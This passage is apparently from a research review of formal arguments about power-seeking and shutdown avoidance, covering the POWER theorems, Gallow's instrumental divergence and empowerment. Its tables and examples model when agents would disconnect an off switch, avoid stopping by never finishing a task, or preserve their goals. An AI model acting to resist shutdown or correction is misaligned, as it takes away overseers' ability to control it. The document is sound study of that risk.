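
Krakovna and Kramar describe a learned goal as a set of features that the agent favours or disfavours, but for simplicity they treat it as a separate reward for each state. An agent that learned to want coins will presumably want them on a new level too, so we can infer something from training about how it values states it has never visited. If the only goals compatible with CoinRun training are wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end, both favour running over shutting down, since shutdown provides neither. If the agent had instead learned to want whatever its user asked for,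 it would shut down on request, however many other states it could reach.

### Are the swapped goals beside the point?

An agent acts on the goal it has, so we can't predict what it will do from the fact that most rearrangements of that goal favour staying on. Thorstad therefore calls talk about rearranged goals "motivationally inert". He thinks its defenders must mean that an agent's willingness to shut down is a matter of luck, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the other goals.

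His reply is an example in which he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100, and he doesn't think it is mere luck that his values aren't the other way around. He then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. Some crime is now the best choice in 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four numbers, up from one of the two ways before. Yet the longer list of crimes doesn't make him any more likely to be a criminal.

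The example works because robbery, blackmail and murder all harm her. An upbringing that teaches someone to avoid harming people rules out all three, just as a single weight on being alive covered all 1,000 ways of surviving. If an agent's goals depend on shared features like these, the number of states is a poor guide to how hard the agent is to train well.

But the example assumes that the upbringing succeeded. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect training to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That training may be enough for the agent to reach the conclusion, but it would also have to care which option is better. The CoinRun agent received correct feedback throughout its training and still didn't learn to pursue the coin. Thorstad answers that cases like this involve very simple systems, and that the range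 of such mistakes narrows as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments.

Turner and colleagues accept that the count is not a forecast. They say that one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking "in the absence of prior information", but that we do have information, since designers usually try to specify good rewards. They reply that it may still be hard to specify goals that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

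Suppose that for each goal that favours shutdown, n goals favour staying on, and that training makes each shutdown goal w times as likely as each of the others. The chance of getting an agent that shuts down is then w/(w+n). This reaches 50% when w = n, so training has to favour each shutdown goal 2 to 1 if there are two survival outcomes (n = 2), and 999 to 1 if there are 999.

Turner and colleagues worry that w may not grow fast enough as environments get larger. Thorstad thinks n is the wrong number to start from, because training doesn't choose between thousands of unrelated goals. If training teaches an agent to value a feature such as obeying a request to stop, that lesson applies to every state in which someone makes the request. Krakovna and Kramar's model leaves that possibility out, because it lets every unvisited state have a reward unrelated to anything the agent learned.

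## How does the list of available actions change the result?

When goals can reward what an agent does as well as the situations it reaches, the share of goals that favour a choice depends on how many actions the modeller listed. The opening of *Montezuma's Revenge* is an example small enough to count by hand.

### Five first moves

The player begins on a platform with a ladder leading down, and can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Going up does nothing. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent that looks only at its first move. Its goal assigns a separate reward to each of the five moves, and the agent picks the move with the highest reward.

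If down has the highest reward, swapping its reward with any other move's makes that move best. There are four other moves, so in every orbit at least four times as many goals favour some other move as favour down. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same ratio for an agent that has to discover the rewards by trial and error. Each move always gives the same reward, so the agent needs to try each only once, and the probability that it has tried all five moves approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of trials grows.

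Changing the number of buttons for each move changes the ratio, even though the temple stays the same. If ten buttons trigger the jump instead of one, and each has its own reward, there are thirteen alternatives to down and the ratio becomes 13 to 1. With one jump button and eight buttons for down, it is 4 to 8, and most goals favour going down the ladder.

| Buttons | Other moves against down | Goals favouring another move, if each button has its own reward | The same, if each next state has its own reward |
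| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One for each move | 4 to 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Ten for jump | 13 to 1 | 93% | 80% |
| Eight for down | 4 to 8 | 33% | 80% |

The percentages assume independent rewards. The last column also assumes that the five moves lead to five different states and that the agent cares only about the next state. That column stays the same when buttons are added, because they don't let the agent reach any new states.

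### Duplicate buttons

Turner and colleagues call two actions equivalent at a state if they give the same chance of reaching each next state. Their 2021 theorems put rewards on states, so equivalent actions are equally good for every goal. Policies that differ only in which equivalent action they use produce the same visit counts, so adding a duplicate action leaves the set of possible visit counts unchanged. Duplicates therefore have no effect on POWER or on which outcomes are best.

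The formal models contain many duplicate actions because the same list of actions applies in every state. With three actions, the eight-state map has 3⁸ = 6,561 policies, and merging the duplicates leaves the 96 counted earlier.

An action can be a duplicate in one state and useful in another. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2010) simulated a taxi on a grid of 25 squares. The taxi has six actions: four moves, "pick up" and "drop off". The last two do nothing unless a passenger is in the right place. There are 6³ = 216 possible sequences of three actions, but the plotted empowerment values range from 1.55 to 2.75 in natural logarithms, equivalent to only about 5 to 16 distinct outcomes. This is because many sequences end on the same square and a fifth of the moves go astray at random. Empowerment rises near a waiting passenger, because "pick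 up" has an effect there.

Duplicate actions do matter to an agent that explores by trying actions at random. Turner and colleagues' environment has five final states, two of them hidden behind rare actions. One intermediate state leads easily to two of the final states. In a second, almost every action leads to a third final state, and each hidden one can be reached by only a single action. With uniform rewards and full patience, an agent that knows the whole map has POWER 2/3 in the first intermediate state and 3/4 in the second. Because most of the second state's actions are duplicates, a random explorer will practically never find the hidden final states. Its best result there averages 1/2, so the first state gives it more control.

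### Which agents have goals about actions?

Rewards on actions make sense when the actions themselves matter, as for a program that pays a fee for each request it sends or a language model that people grade on the words it writes. A delivery robot judged only by whether the parcels arrive is better suited to rewards on states. Even when rewards depend on actions, duplicate actions should rarely have independent rewards. For example, two buttons that send the same request incur the same fee. If all ten jump buttons must earn the same reward, the ratio goes back to 4 to 1.

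The two ways of counting can give opposite answers about which move most goals favour. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that the player will die unless it goes down. If we count actions, 80% of goals still favour something other than down. If we count outcomes, and death leads to one final state while survival leads to nine, 90% of goals favour going down.

Turner and Tadepalli consider the tendency over actions less concerning and less useful in practice. That seems right, since people mostly want to redirect an AI system from one task, and so one outcome, to another. They compare the difference between actions and outcomes to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination.

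### Shutdown as an item on the list

On the eight-state map, shutting down is something the agent does, and the agent can avoid it by going left or right. A real machine usually shuts down because a person switches it off, and the machine may have no action that affects the switch.

Suppose a machine can settle into job A or job B, and at every step there is a 1% chance that its operator switches it off for good. If none of its actions affects the operator, every policy eventually leads to the Off state. The long-run average reward is then always the reward for being in Off, so a fully patient agent has no reason to resist shutdown, whatever its goal. Corollary 6.14, by which most goals favour ending up somewhere other than a given final state, doesn't apply here because Off is the only final state.

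If we add one action that disconnects the switch, the lasting outcomes are Off, job A and job B. By the counting rule, disconnecting the switch is then the better choice for 2/3 of goals.

The attempt might fail, and the result depends more on what happens after a failure than on how often the attempt fails. If a failed attempt leads to Off, a patient agent loses nothing by trying, since the operator would have switched it off anyway. The share of goals that favour trying therefore stays at 2/3 even if the attempt works only 1% of the time. If the operator instead scraps the machine after a failed attempt, and being scrapped has its own reward, then with uniform rewards the share is 1/2 + q/6, where q is the probability of success.

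| What the model contains | Goals favouring an attempt |
| --- | --- |
| No action that affects the switch | 0% |
| An action that always disconnects it | 67% |
| An action that works 1% of the time, with failure leading to Off | 67% |
| An action that works 90% of the time, with failure leading to scrapping | 65% |
| An action that works 1% of the time, with failure leading to scrapping | 50% |

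Turner and colleagues write that agents of this patient kind "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". The table supports this claim wherever that condition holds and the agent can lose no more by acting than by doing nothing. In the first row the condition fails, so the claim doesn't apply. *The Veto Variable* makes a similar distinction. If human intervention would set back an agent's goal, the agent has an incentive to make intervention less likely only if it has a worthwhile action for doing so, and otherwise has only "a regret".

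A modeller might, however, leave out an action that the machine can really take, and the model would then give a false 0%. Even a short list of actions can also allow a huge number of sequences. As Jung and colleagues note, N actions give Nⁿ sequences of length n, so an agent with five keys can type about 95 trillion different sequences of 20 keystrokes. If one of them disables the switch, the agent in the model can avoid shutdown, even though nobody listed that sequence as a single choice (a macro-action). Taking away a tool or a permission helps only if no remaining sequence has the same effect.

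### Can the agent take it back?

Turner and colleagues' theorems are easiest to apply at forks with separate outcomes, which they think are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions. But whether shutdown is irreversible depends on what else the model allows.

Suppose that after a shutdown, engineers may restart the machine, which then runs undisturbed. If a restart is certain, shutting down and avoiding shutdown are equally good for a fully patient agent, whatever its goal. If the chance of a restart is 99%, avoiding shutdown is still better for 2/3 of goals, because shutting down carries a 1% risk of staying off, which is worse for those goals than running.

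However, the agent gains much less by avoiding a shutdown if it is likely to be restarted. For a goal that gives a reward of 0.9 to the best job and 0.4 to Off, avoiding a permanent shutdown raises average reward by 0.5, while avoiding a shutdown with a 99% chance of restart raises it by only 0.005. In the second case, if resisting lowered average reward by 0.01, the agent would do better to let the operator switch it off. The theorems depend only on which option is better for each goal, not on how much better, so their conclusion is the same for a nearly reversible shutdown as for a permanent one.

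### Actions on a dial

Turner and colleagues' theorems assume a finite list of actions, but a steering angle or a speed can take any value in a range. To count these actions, someone has to choose a finite set of values from the range.

Suppose a controller can launch a cart at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. Above 5, the cart crashes, and every crash ends in the same wreck. At 5 or below, it rolls to a stop, and where it stops depends on its launch speed.

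| Speed settings on the list | Safe | Crash | Goals favouring a safe speed, if each setting has its own reward | The same, if each final state has its own reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11, evenly spaced in speed | 6 | 5 | 55% | 86% |
| 101, evenly spaced in speed | 51 | 50 | 50% | 98% |
| 101, evenly spaced in kinetic energy | 26 | 75 | 26% | 96% |

Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so half the top speed is a quarter of the top energy. The cart's settings can be spaced evenly by speed or by energy, and neither spacing is more natural. When rewards are assigned to settings, most goals favour a safe speed under one spacing and an unsafe speed under the other. Assigning rewards to final states avoids this reversal, but the share of goals that favour a safe speed then climbs towards 100% as the grid gets finer, because each extra stopping point is another outcome a goal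 can favour. If goals depend only on whether the cart is wrecked and which of three loading bays it stops in, 75% favour a safe speed on any grid fine enough to reach all three bays.

Empowerment has a similar problem. Jung and colleagues allow continuous states but keep a finite list of actions for simplicity. They note that if every action leads to a different state, empowerment is always at its maximum, the logarithm of the number of actions, so it depends only on the length of the list. They therefore add a little random noise to deterministic simulations and interpret it as the limited precision of motors or sensors. Settings that differ by less than the noise then count as nearly the same action. For a physical robot, an engineer can measure that precision and use it to justify the choice of actions.

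### Random desires without a map

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, starts from decisions instead of maps. He imagines a superintelligence that assigns a number to each way the world might turn out, and he draws the numbers at random. The numbers are independent of one another. Each has the same expected value and is as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it. For some results he also assumes that the numbers all follow the same normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

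He then lets each world include a record of which action the agent took, so no world can follow from two different actions. He calls this a "grand world" decision and argues that real decisions are of this kind. For example, an agent calculating digits of π might dislike having to stop to conquer humanity. In effect, this puts rewards on actions, and ten jump buttons would count as ten different options.

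In a single choice with fixed consequences, the agent is as likely to prefer any action A to any action B as B to A. With n actions available, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, so the minimum is 25% for three actions and about 6% for the five opening moves of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The majorities for going right on Turner and colleagues' map are consistent with this, because going right leads to a further choice.

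Gallow finds that three biases remain:

- **Leaving less to chance.** An action with many possible results tends to have a middling value, like shutdown when chance picks its version, while a certain result can be extremely good or extremely bad. Suppose one of three actions has a certain result and the other two each have four equally likely results. With normally distributed desires, the certain action is best about 40% of the time and the others about 30% each.
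- **Keeping more choices for later.** Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different one. With ten prizes, the counting rule gives a 90% chance that it waits on the first day.
- **Keeping its desires.** An agent can keep its present desires and later choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it choose the first. Keeping them offers the better of two worlds and changing them offers one, so keeping them wins 2/3 of the time if all three values come from the same distribution.

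Tarsney gives a case where an extra choice does not make an agent more likely to move toward it. Going up gives a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. Going down leads to a choice between two lotteries. The first gives a 1/3 chance of outcome 1 and a 1/2 chance of outcome 2, and the second gives a 1/6 chance of outcome 1 and a 2/3 chance of outcome 2. Outcome 3 has a 1/6 chance in both. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and one with the opposite preference goes down and picks the second lottery. Neither agent picks the first lottery, and each direction is equally likely.

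*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper accepted by *Philosophical Studies* whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's calculation of a bias towards keeping desires doesn't assume such a requirement. His agent keeps its desires only when it prefers what follows from keeping them, and he agrees that in some decisions changing them is the better means.

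### Why Gallow thinks the biases are too weak

Bostrom's thesis is about survival, resources and better technology, but Gallow's biases don't reliably favour any of these. An agent that improves its own thinking may leave more to chance, since it can't foresee what it will do afterwards. An agent might also have fewer choices in a world without humans, because people's actions keep forcing decisions on it.

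His clearest example is Russian roulette. At each stage the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so randomly chosen desires tend to favour it. In a version with at most two rounds, where each way of living or dying has its own normally distributed value, about 64% of desires favour playing the first round. If desires depend only on whether the agent lives or dies, half of them favour the safe option.

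Gallow also points out that an action can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. So even if a random agent were somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, it might be very unlikely to do either.

*The Veto Variable* replies that the incentive to avoid shutdown doesn't depend on how we draw the goals, because shutdown sets back any goal that needs the agent to keep running for a while. But the paper accepts that we can't make a prediction from an incentive's direction without knowing its size. Thorstad takes Gallow's result to mean that the argument for power-seeking needs more substantive assumptions about what artificial agents are like and what they want.

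Estimating how likely a superintelligence is to resist shutdown requires assumptions about the decisions it will face, as well as about its desires. Gallow assigns probabilities to desires but not to decisions, because he knows of no natural way to describe the space of all the decisions an agent could face. He therefore can't calculate how often a superintelligence would have the chance to resist shutdown, or how many other options it would have at the time.

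## How long is one decision step, and why does it matter?

The theorems discount rewards per step, but an environment model doesn't specify how long a step lasts, so the same discount factor γ can represent very different goals. Suppose γ = 0.99. If a step is one minute, a reward an hour away keeps 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%, of its weight. If a step is one second, the same reward keeps 0.99³⁶⁰⁰, about 2 parts in 10¹⁶, so the agent has almost no reason to pursue it.

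### Keeping the goal fixed when the step changes

To correct for this, one can raise γ to the power of the new step length divided by the old one. Going from minutes to seconds, 0.99 becomes 0.99^(1/60), or about 0.99983, and a reward an hour away again keeps 55% of its weight. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) defines a model with this correction, in which the agent observes and acts once every δ, holds its action in between, and discounts by γ^δ per step. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) compares learning methods with and without adjustments for step length. Even the version that leaves rewards and learning rates unchanged scales γ, "to prevent unfair shortsightedness".

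Without the correction, a finer step can erase a majority. On the eight-state map, going right beats shutting down for 1/2 + γ/6 of goals when rewards are uniform, because the agent spends one step at R0 before it reaches the room. Suppose that step lasts a minute and a modeller divides it into shorter ones:

| Step length | Right beats shutdown, γ = 0.9 at every step length | Corrected γ | Right beats shutdown, corrected γ |
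| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 65% | 0.9 | 65% |
| 10 seconds | 59% | 0.983 | 65% |
| 1 second | 50.03% | 0.998 | 65% |

The second column falls towards an even split as γ approaches 0, where only the next state matters. Near γ = 1, the best action depends on the lasting outcomes, and right beats shutdown for two-thirds of goals. Shortening the step without adjusting γ moves the agent away from the two-thirds result and towards the even split.

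Lengthening the step can also make a theorem apply where it didn't before. If one step takes the agent straight from Start to R1, R0 drops out of the model. An agent that goes right can then occupy a single state from the next step onwards, just as one that shuts down does. Proposition 6.9 now covers this choice at every discount rate, though it didn't on the original map. The share for uniform rewards is still 1/2 + γ/6, but no orbit can have a majority for shutdown.

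An agent's γ can't be inferred from its behaviour alone. Turner and colleagues prove that for any goal at one discount rate, there is a goal at any other rate with the same optimal policies. Suppose a goal assigns 1 to R2, 0.5 to Off and 0 to everything else. With γ = 0.9 the agent goes right, and with γ = 0.1 it shuts down. Under their construction, the agent with γ = 0.1 goes right again if its goal assigns 9 to R2, 8 to R0 and R1, and 4.5 to Off. The new reward for R0 includes some of the value of reaching R2 later, so it depends on R2's reward. A count over goals whose rewards are independent across states therefore gives different answers at different discount rates.

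Real steps also vary in length. De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual formula gives the first reward full weight however long it takes to arrive. Their version discounts the first reward for that time too. With γ = 0.5 per second (about 0.98 per step for a robot that acts every 30 milliseconds), a first reward keeps 97% of its weight after 40 milliseconds and 50% after a second. When all steps have the same length, this change multiplies every value by the same number, so it doesn't affect any choice.

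They tested the case where it does matter on a simulated servo motor, with target steps of 40, 80 and 120 milliseconds, random variation and an occasional delay of about a second. With both versions tuned, theirs never did worse and sometimes did significantly better. POWER has the fault they describe because it uses the same γ for every step, so it discounts an action that takes a second as much as one that takes a day.

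### Neighbouring states

Proposition 5.5 bounds the POWER gap between two states that can reach each other in one step. For rewards from 0 to 1, the gap is at most 1−γ, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99. This is because an agent in the worse state can step to the better one and follow the best plan from there, starting one step late, and one step carries only 1−γ of the total weight.

Suppose a robot needs an hour to travel between two warehouses. With one-minute steps, the warehouses are 60 steps apart, and summing the bound over those steps allows their POWER to differ by up to 0.6. If a modeller switches to one-hour steps and keeps γ = 0.99, the warehouses are one step apart and their POWER can differ by only 0.01. Longer steps put more pairs of states within one step of each other, so POWER becomes nearly equal across all the places the robot can go and return from. The POWER of shutdown still differs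 clearly from the rest, because the robot can't return from it.

However, this flattening occurs only if γ is not corrected for the longer step. With the correction, γ for a one-hour step is 0.55 and the bound rises to 0.45. Keeping γ at 0.99 makes the robot 60 times as patient. The bound is often loose. In the left-hand room of the eight-state map, for example, the actual gap between L1 and L2 is about 0.001 at γ = 0.99 and 0.05 at γ = 0.55.

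### Actions that take many steps

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gave the standard treatment of actions of different lengths. It defines a macro-action by the set of states where the agent can start it, a policy to follow, and a rule for when it ends. For example, "open the door" might start anywhere with a door in view, have the agent reach for the knob and turn it, and end when the door is open.

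An ordinary environment model with a fixed list of macro-actions is provably a semi-Markov model, in which each action also has a duration. If a macro-action takes k steps, the agent discounts whatever follows by γᵏ, so bundling steps together doesn't make it discount later rewards any less.

Adding macro-actions to a list of single-step actions does not change the best achievable value of any state, so it does not change POWER either. Replacing the single steps with macro-actions can change both. Sutton and colleagues used a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, with macro-actions that take the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its hallways. When the goal was a hallway, two rounds of calculation with macro-actions found the best policy. After two rounds with single steps, accurate values had spread only two cells from the goal. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, the agent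 could never reach it using only the hallway macro-actions. A count of outcomes based on those macro-actions alone would leave out every such goal.

Durations also matter to a fully patient agent, which cares about average reward. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (Saha, Deb and colleagues, 2026) defines this average in a semi-Markov model as total reward divided by total time, not by the number of decisions. A job that gives a reward of 3 and takes ten hours is therefore worse than one that gives a reward of 1 and takes an hour.

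On the eight-state map, an agent that alternates between L1 and L2 spends half its time in each if all visits last equally long. If a visit to L2 lasts nine minutes and a visit to L1 lasts one, it spends 90% of its time in L2. The map's states and arrows are unchanged, but with uniform rewards the share of goals that favour going left rises from 29% to 37%, and the share that favours shutdown falls from 24% to 21%.

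### "Finish the task, then stop"

A macro-action can also hide a decision. Suppose a machine is working on a task, which it can leave unfinished for as long as it likes. When it finishes, it can switch itself off or move on to job A or job B. For a patient agent with independent rewards, the counting rule gives these results:

| What the model contains | Goals under which the machine avoids stopping |
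| --- | --- |
| Single steps | 75% |
| Only "finish the task, then stop" | 0% |
| "Finish, then stop", "finish, then do A" and "finish, then do B" | 67% |
| Single steps, but a program switches the machine off when the task is finished | 50% |

In the second row, the point at which the machine could decline to stop falls partway through an action, where the model gives it no choice. The result is 0% because the list of actions leaves out the alternatives, not because the actions are long. The third row has equally long actions, and under most goals the machine still avoids stopping.

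Sutton and colleagues consider it unnecessarily limiting to treat macro-actions as indivisible. They prove that an agent never does worse, and sometimes does better, if it switches to another macro-action at any step where switching is worth more than continuing. In one of their examples, an agent travelling between landmarks takes 600 steps if it completes every macro-action, 474 if it can interrupt them and 425 if it plans every small movement.

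An agent that interrupts itself in this way would reconsider "finish the task, then stop" just before stopping. If jobs A and B are on the list at that point, it takes one of them whenever its goal values that job above being off. If stopping is the only option on the list, it stops.

So the second row is correct only for a machine that can't reconsider. A program that cuts the power when the task is finished removes one decision, but the machine can still avoid being switched off by never finishing, as the last row shows. A time limit would prevent that too.

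### Tokens, tool calls, turns and tasks

Researchers who train language models by trial and error have defined a step in very different ways. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on estimating how promising a half-written text is, treats each token (a word or fragment of a word) as one action. A special token ends the text, so the choice between stopping and continuing comes up at every token. The reward comes only at the end, and γ is 1.

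At the other extreme, *CPGD* (2025) describes a common formulation in which the whole response is one action and the episode then ends. *SeeUPO* (2026) notes that this turns a task with a single response into a "contextual bandit", a one-off choice made in a given situation. Here γ has no effect, and the agent has no later choices to keep open.

Some papers on agents that use tools choose a step of intermediate length. *Let It Flow* (2025) defines an action as everything the model writes up to a tool call or the end of the task, and applies the discount factor γ once per action, on the grounds that "the vast majority of tokens have no external effect". *Agent-R1* (2025) also treats each round of interaction as one action.

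*Turn-PPO* (2025) describes a problem with treating each token as a decision step. The state grows by one token per step within a response, but by a whole block of outside text between responses. The time a step takes also varies, since a tool may take milliseconds or hours to return that text.

Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, treat each complete output of the model, such as a search query or a final answer, as one macro-action, which they call a turn. The model receives nothing from outside during a turn. The researchers prove that with no discounting (γ = 1) and the same rules for rewards and stopping, every policy has the same expected reward whether steps are counted in tokens or in turns.

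They also have evidence that turns are a natural unit. In 2,048 runs of a search agent, each about eight turns long, they examined a learned estimate of how well the run would end. In the median run, 89.5% of the variation in that estimate was between turns rather than within them. All the runs came from training this one agent, so other agents may differ.

The equivalence breaks down when γ is below 1. Suppose a user makes two requests, and for each one the agent produces four outputs of 500 tokens, ending in a tool call or an answer. "Turn" can also mean everything an agent does between two messages from its user, so the table lists that separately:

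| One step is | Steps in the task | Where the agent can choose to stop or go on | Weight of a reward at the end, γ = 0.99 per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A token | 4,000 | At every token | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| An output ending in a tool call or answer | 8 | Each time a tool result or message arrives | 92% |
| Everything between two user messages | 2 | Only when the user writes again | 98% |
| The whole task | 1 | Nowhere after the start | 99% |

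To match a γ of 0.99 per output, the token model would need a γ of about 0.99998, and the match holds only if every output has 500 tokens. When lengths vary, discounting per token favours short outputs, unlike discounting per output.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) use this effect on purpose in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. They discount rewards to shorten a model's reasoning, and describe the discount as a small penalty per token. They report shorter reasoning with no loss of accuracy. Suppose a model can answer after 500 tokens with a 90% chance of being right, or after 2,000 tokens with a 99% chance. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and γ = 0.999 per token, the short answer is worth about 0.55 and the long one about 0.13, whereas with γ = 1 the long one is worth more.

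*SHAPE* (2026) divides reasoning into segments and lowers the discount factor γ as a segment gets longer. The paper acknowledges that this can in theory change which policy is best, but proves that correct solutions still earn more than incorrect ones at any length.

Here a γ below 1 gives the model a reason to finish sooner, as long as the reward it gets for finishing is positive. If a wrong answer earned −1 and the model expected to be wrong, discounting would give it a reason to put off finishing.

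The whole-task row is the most likely to mislead someone asking whether an agent would avoid being stopped. A model that treats "complete the user's request" as a single action can't represent an agent that changes course halfway, even though the language model produces its output one token at a time. If the actions instead include every text the agent could write, they include texts in which it disables its off switch along the way, so the model can represent that choice. But each text is fixed in advance, so the modeled agent can't react to what its tools return.

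For this question, the best choice of step seems to be one output ending in a tool call. The outside world can't respond to anything shorter, and a longer step would hide points where the agent receives new information and can act on it. One output can still contain a long plan, such as a script that runs for hours and restarts the agent when it finishes. A modeller would then need to include the script's duration and effects, because the agent makes no further decisions while it runs.

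## Are money, compute and influence hubs or bottlenecks in these models?

People who argue that almost any agent would want power usually mean money, computing power and influence over others. Turner and colleagues use "money is power" as their first illustration, but their formal model contains only states and transitions. Someone therefore has to decide how to represent money in the model before asking whether most goals favour getting it. Money could be a hub, a state from which the agent can quickly reach many others, or a bottleneck, a state that many routes between other states must pass through.

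### Two rooms and a corridor

Suppose two rooms have five spots each. From any spot, the agent can stay put or step to any other in the same room. One spot in each room is next to a door, and a corridor of three spots joins the two doors, making 13 states in total.

We can measure how much of a hub a state is by counting the other states the agent can reach from it within k steps. We can measure how much of a bottleneck it is by its betweenness, which is the share of shortest routes between every pair of other states that run through it.

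| State | Reached within 1 step | Within 2 steps | Within 3 steps | Betweenness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary spot in a room | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0% |
| Spot next to a door | 5 | 6 | 7 | 48% |
| Middle of the corridor | 2 | 4 | 12 | 55% |

Within one or two steps, the ordinary spot is a better hub than the middle of the corridor. It isn't a bottleneck, since any two spots in a room are one step apart. The middle of the corridor is a bottleneck, but few spots are near it. The spot next to the door is both a hub and a bottleneck. With three steps, the middle of the corridor becomes a better hub than the ordinary spot, because every spot is then within reach.

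Most goals can require an agent to pass through a bottleneck without giving it a reason to visit a hub. Suppose a patient agent starts at an ordinary spot in the left-hand room, and all 13 states have independent rewards. For 7/13 of goals, the best place to settle is in the middle of the corridor or beyond it, so the agent has to reach the middle. Another ordinary spot in the left-hand room is just as good a hub as the starting spot, but only 1/13 of goals give the agent a reason to go there.

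Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) have long looked for bottlenecks because they make useful subgoals. In 2001 Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto had agents look for states, such as doorways, that appeared in successful runs but not in failed ones. Menache, Mannor and Shimkin's Q-cut method (2002) represents the agent's experience as a network and finds places where few connections join large parts of it. Özgür Şimşek and Barto used betweenness itself in 2008. Turner and colleagues cite Q-cut as a method that finds "convergently instrumental" bottlenecks, meaning ones that help with many different goals.

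### POWER and empowerment on the same map

How these states compare in POWER, the rescaled average of the best achievable value over many goals, depends on the agent's patience. With uniform rewards and γ near 0, only the next step counts. The agent can reach three places in one step from the middle of the corridor, five from an ordinary spot and six from a spot next to a door (counting staying put), so POWER is 3/4, 5/6 and 6/7. With γ near 1, POWER is 13/14 everywhere, because the agent can walk to any state and stay there. The corridor doesn't have more POWER than the other states at either extreme.

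Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define empowerment as the most information that an agent's actions can carry to its own sensors:

empowerment = max over ways of choosing actions of [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

H is uncertainty in bits, A is the sequence of actions, and S′ is what the agent senses afterwards. The second term is the uncertainty about S′ that remains once we know the actions. If every action has one certain result, that term is zero and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable sensor readings. In the middle of the corridor, that is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for one step and log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits, for three. Randomness lowers empowerment, so an agent choosing between two destinations has one bit if it always arrives where it intended, but 0.53 bits if it ends up at the other one 10% of the time.

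In a maze of 100 squares, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, meaning that an agent could reach between 11 and 46 squares in five steps, depending on where it started. Squares with more empowerment tended to have a shorter average distance to all the other squares, even though the calculation covered only five steps. Salge and colleagues note that nobody knows how generally this holds, since something just beyond the horizon could change the result.

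A longer horizon doesn't solve the problem. With 100 steps, the agent can get from any square to any other, so empowerment is the same everywhere. Salge and colleagues point out that very detailed sensors have the same effect. An agent that senses every action it has taken, like the machine with the log of button presses, has the same empowerment in every state.

A small change to an agent's sensors can create or remove a hub. In one experiment, an agent could push a box around a grid. When it sensed only its own position, empowerment was the same everywhere. When it also sensed the box's position, empowerment was higher near the box, because the agent could tell apart more of the results of its actions, even though the actions themselves were the same. When the box was too heavy to push, it got in the agent's way, so empowerment was lower near it whether or not the agent could sense it.

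### The centre of what an agent can reach

Earlier researchers suspected that highly empowered states were central, but had mostly seen this in simple experiments. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the claim that also covers random outcomes and continuous states. They distinguish potential empowerment, the control an agent could exert from a state, from effective empowerment, the control that a particular set of behaviours does exert. A hiker on a peak has high potential empowerment, and hiking down different trails on different days is an example of effective empowerment.

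Their theorem equates a state's potential empowerment with the radius of its reachable set. This set contains the distributions over future states, with later visits discounted, that policies starting from the state can produce. The radius is the greatest distance from a central distribution to any member of the set, with the central distribution chosen to make that distance as small as possible. Distance here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts another.

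Suppose a fully patient agent can settle in any of four places. The central distribution gives each place a probability of 1/4. Its distance from each distribution that makes one place certain is log₂ 4, or two bits, so potential empowerment is two bits.

The theorem gives the size of the reachable set around this central distribution, which doesn't quite show that the agent's own state is in the middle of the map. Ji and colleagues support the claim about the agent's state with small grid worlds. When they put a narrow opening between two halves of a grid and set γ to 0.5, empowerment was high at the opening and in the centre of each half. With γ at 0.95, it was highest around the opening. The hub for a patient agent in this grid was therefore the bottleneck, as in the two-room map with a three-step horizon.

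In another grid, the agent could pick up a key that let it into areas it otherwise couldn't enter. A policy that sought potential empowerment fetched the key before going to the middle of the grid. This works only because the model has separate states for being on a square with the key and being there without it. Money the agent carries would likewise have to be part of the state.

However, empowerment is an imperfect guide to how well an agent could pursue a goal it receives later. Ji and colleagues prove that in models with finitely many states, an agent's expected gain from choosing the best of its skills is at least a fixed multiple of those skills' effective empowerment, if rewards treat all states alike. But this is only a lower bound, so the state with more empowerment may still be worse for achieving goals. Suppose an agent can choose between two places with certainty, or among three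 places with an 80% chance of reaching the one it wants and a 10% chance of each of the others. For a fully patient agent with uniform rewards:

| What the agent can do | Empowerment | POWER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose between two places reliably | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| Choose among three places unreliably | 0.66 bits | 0.675 |

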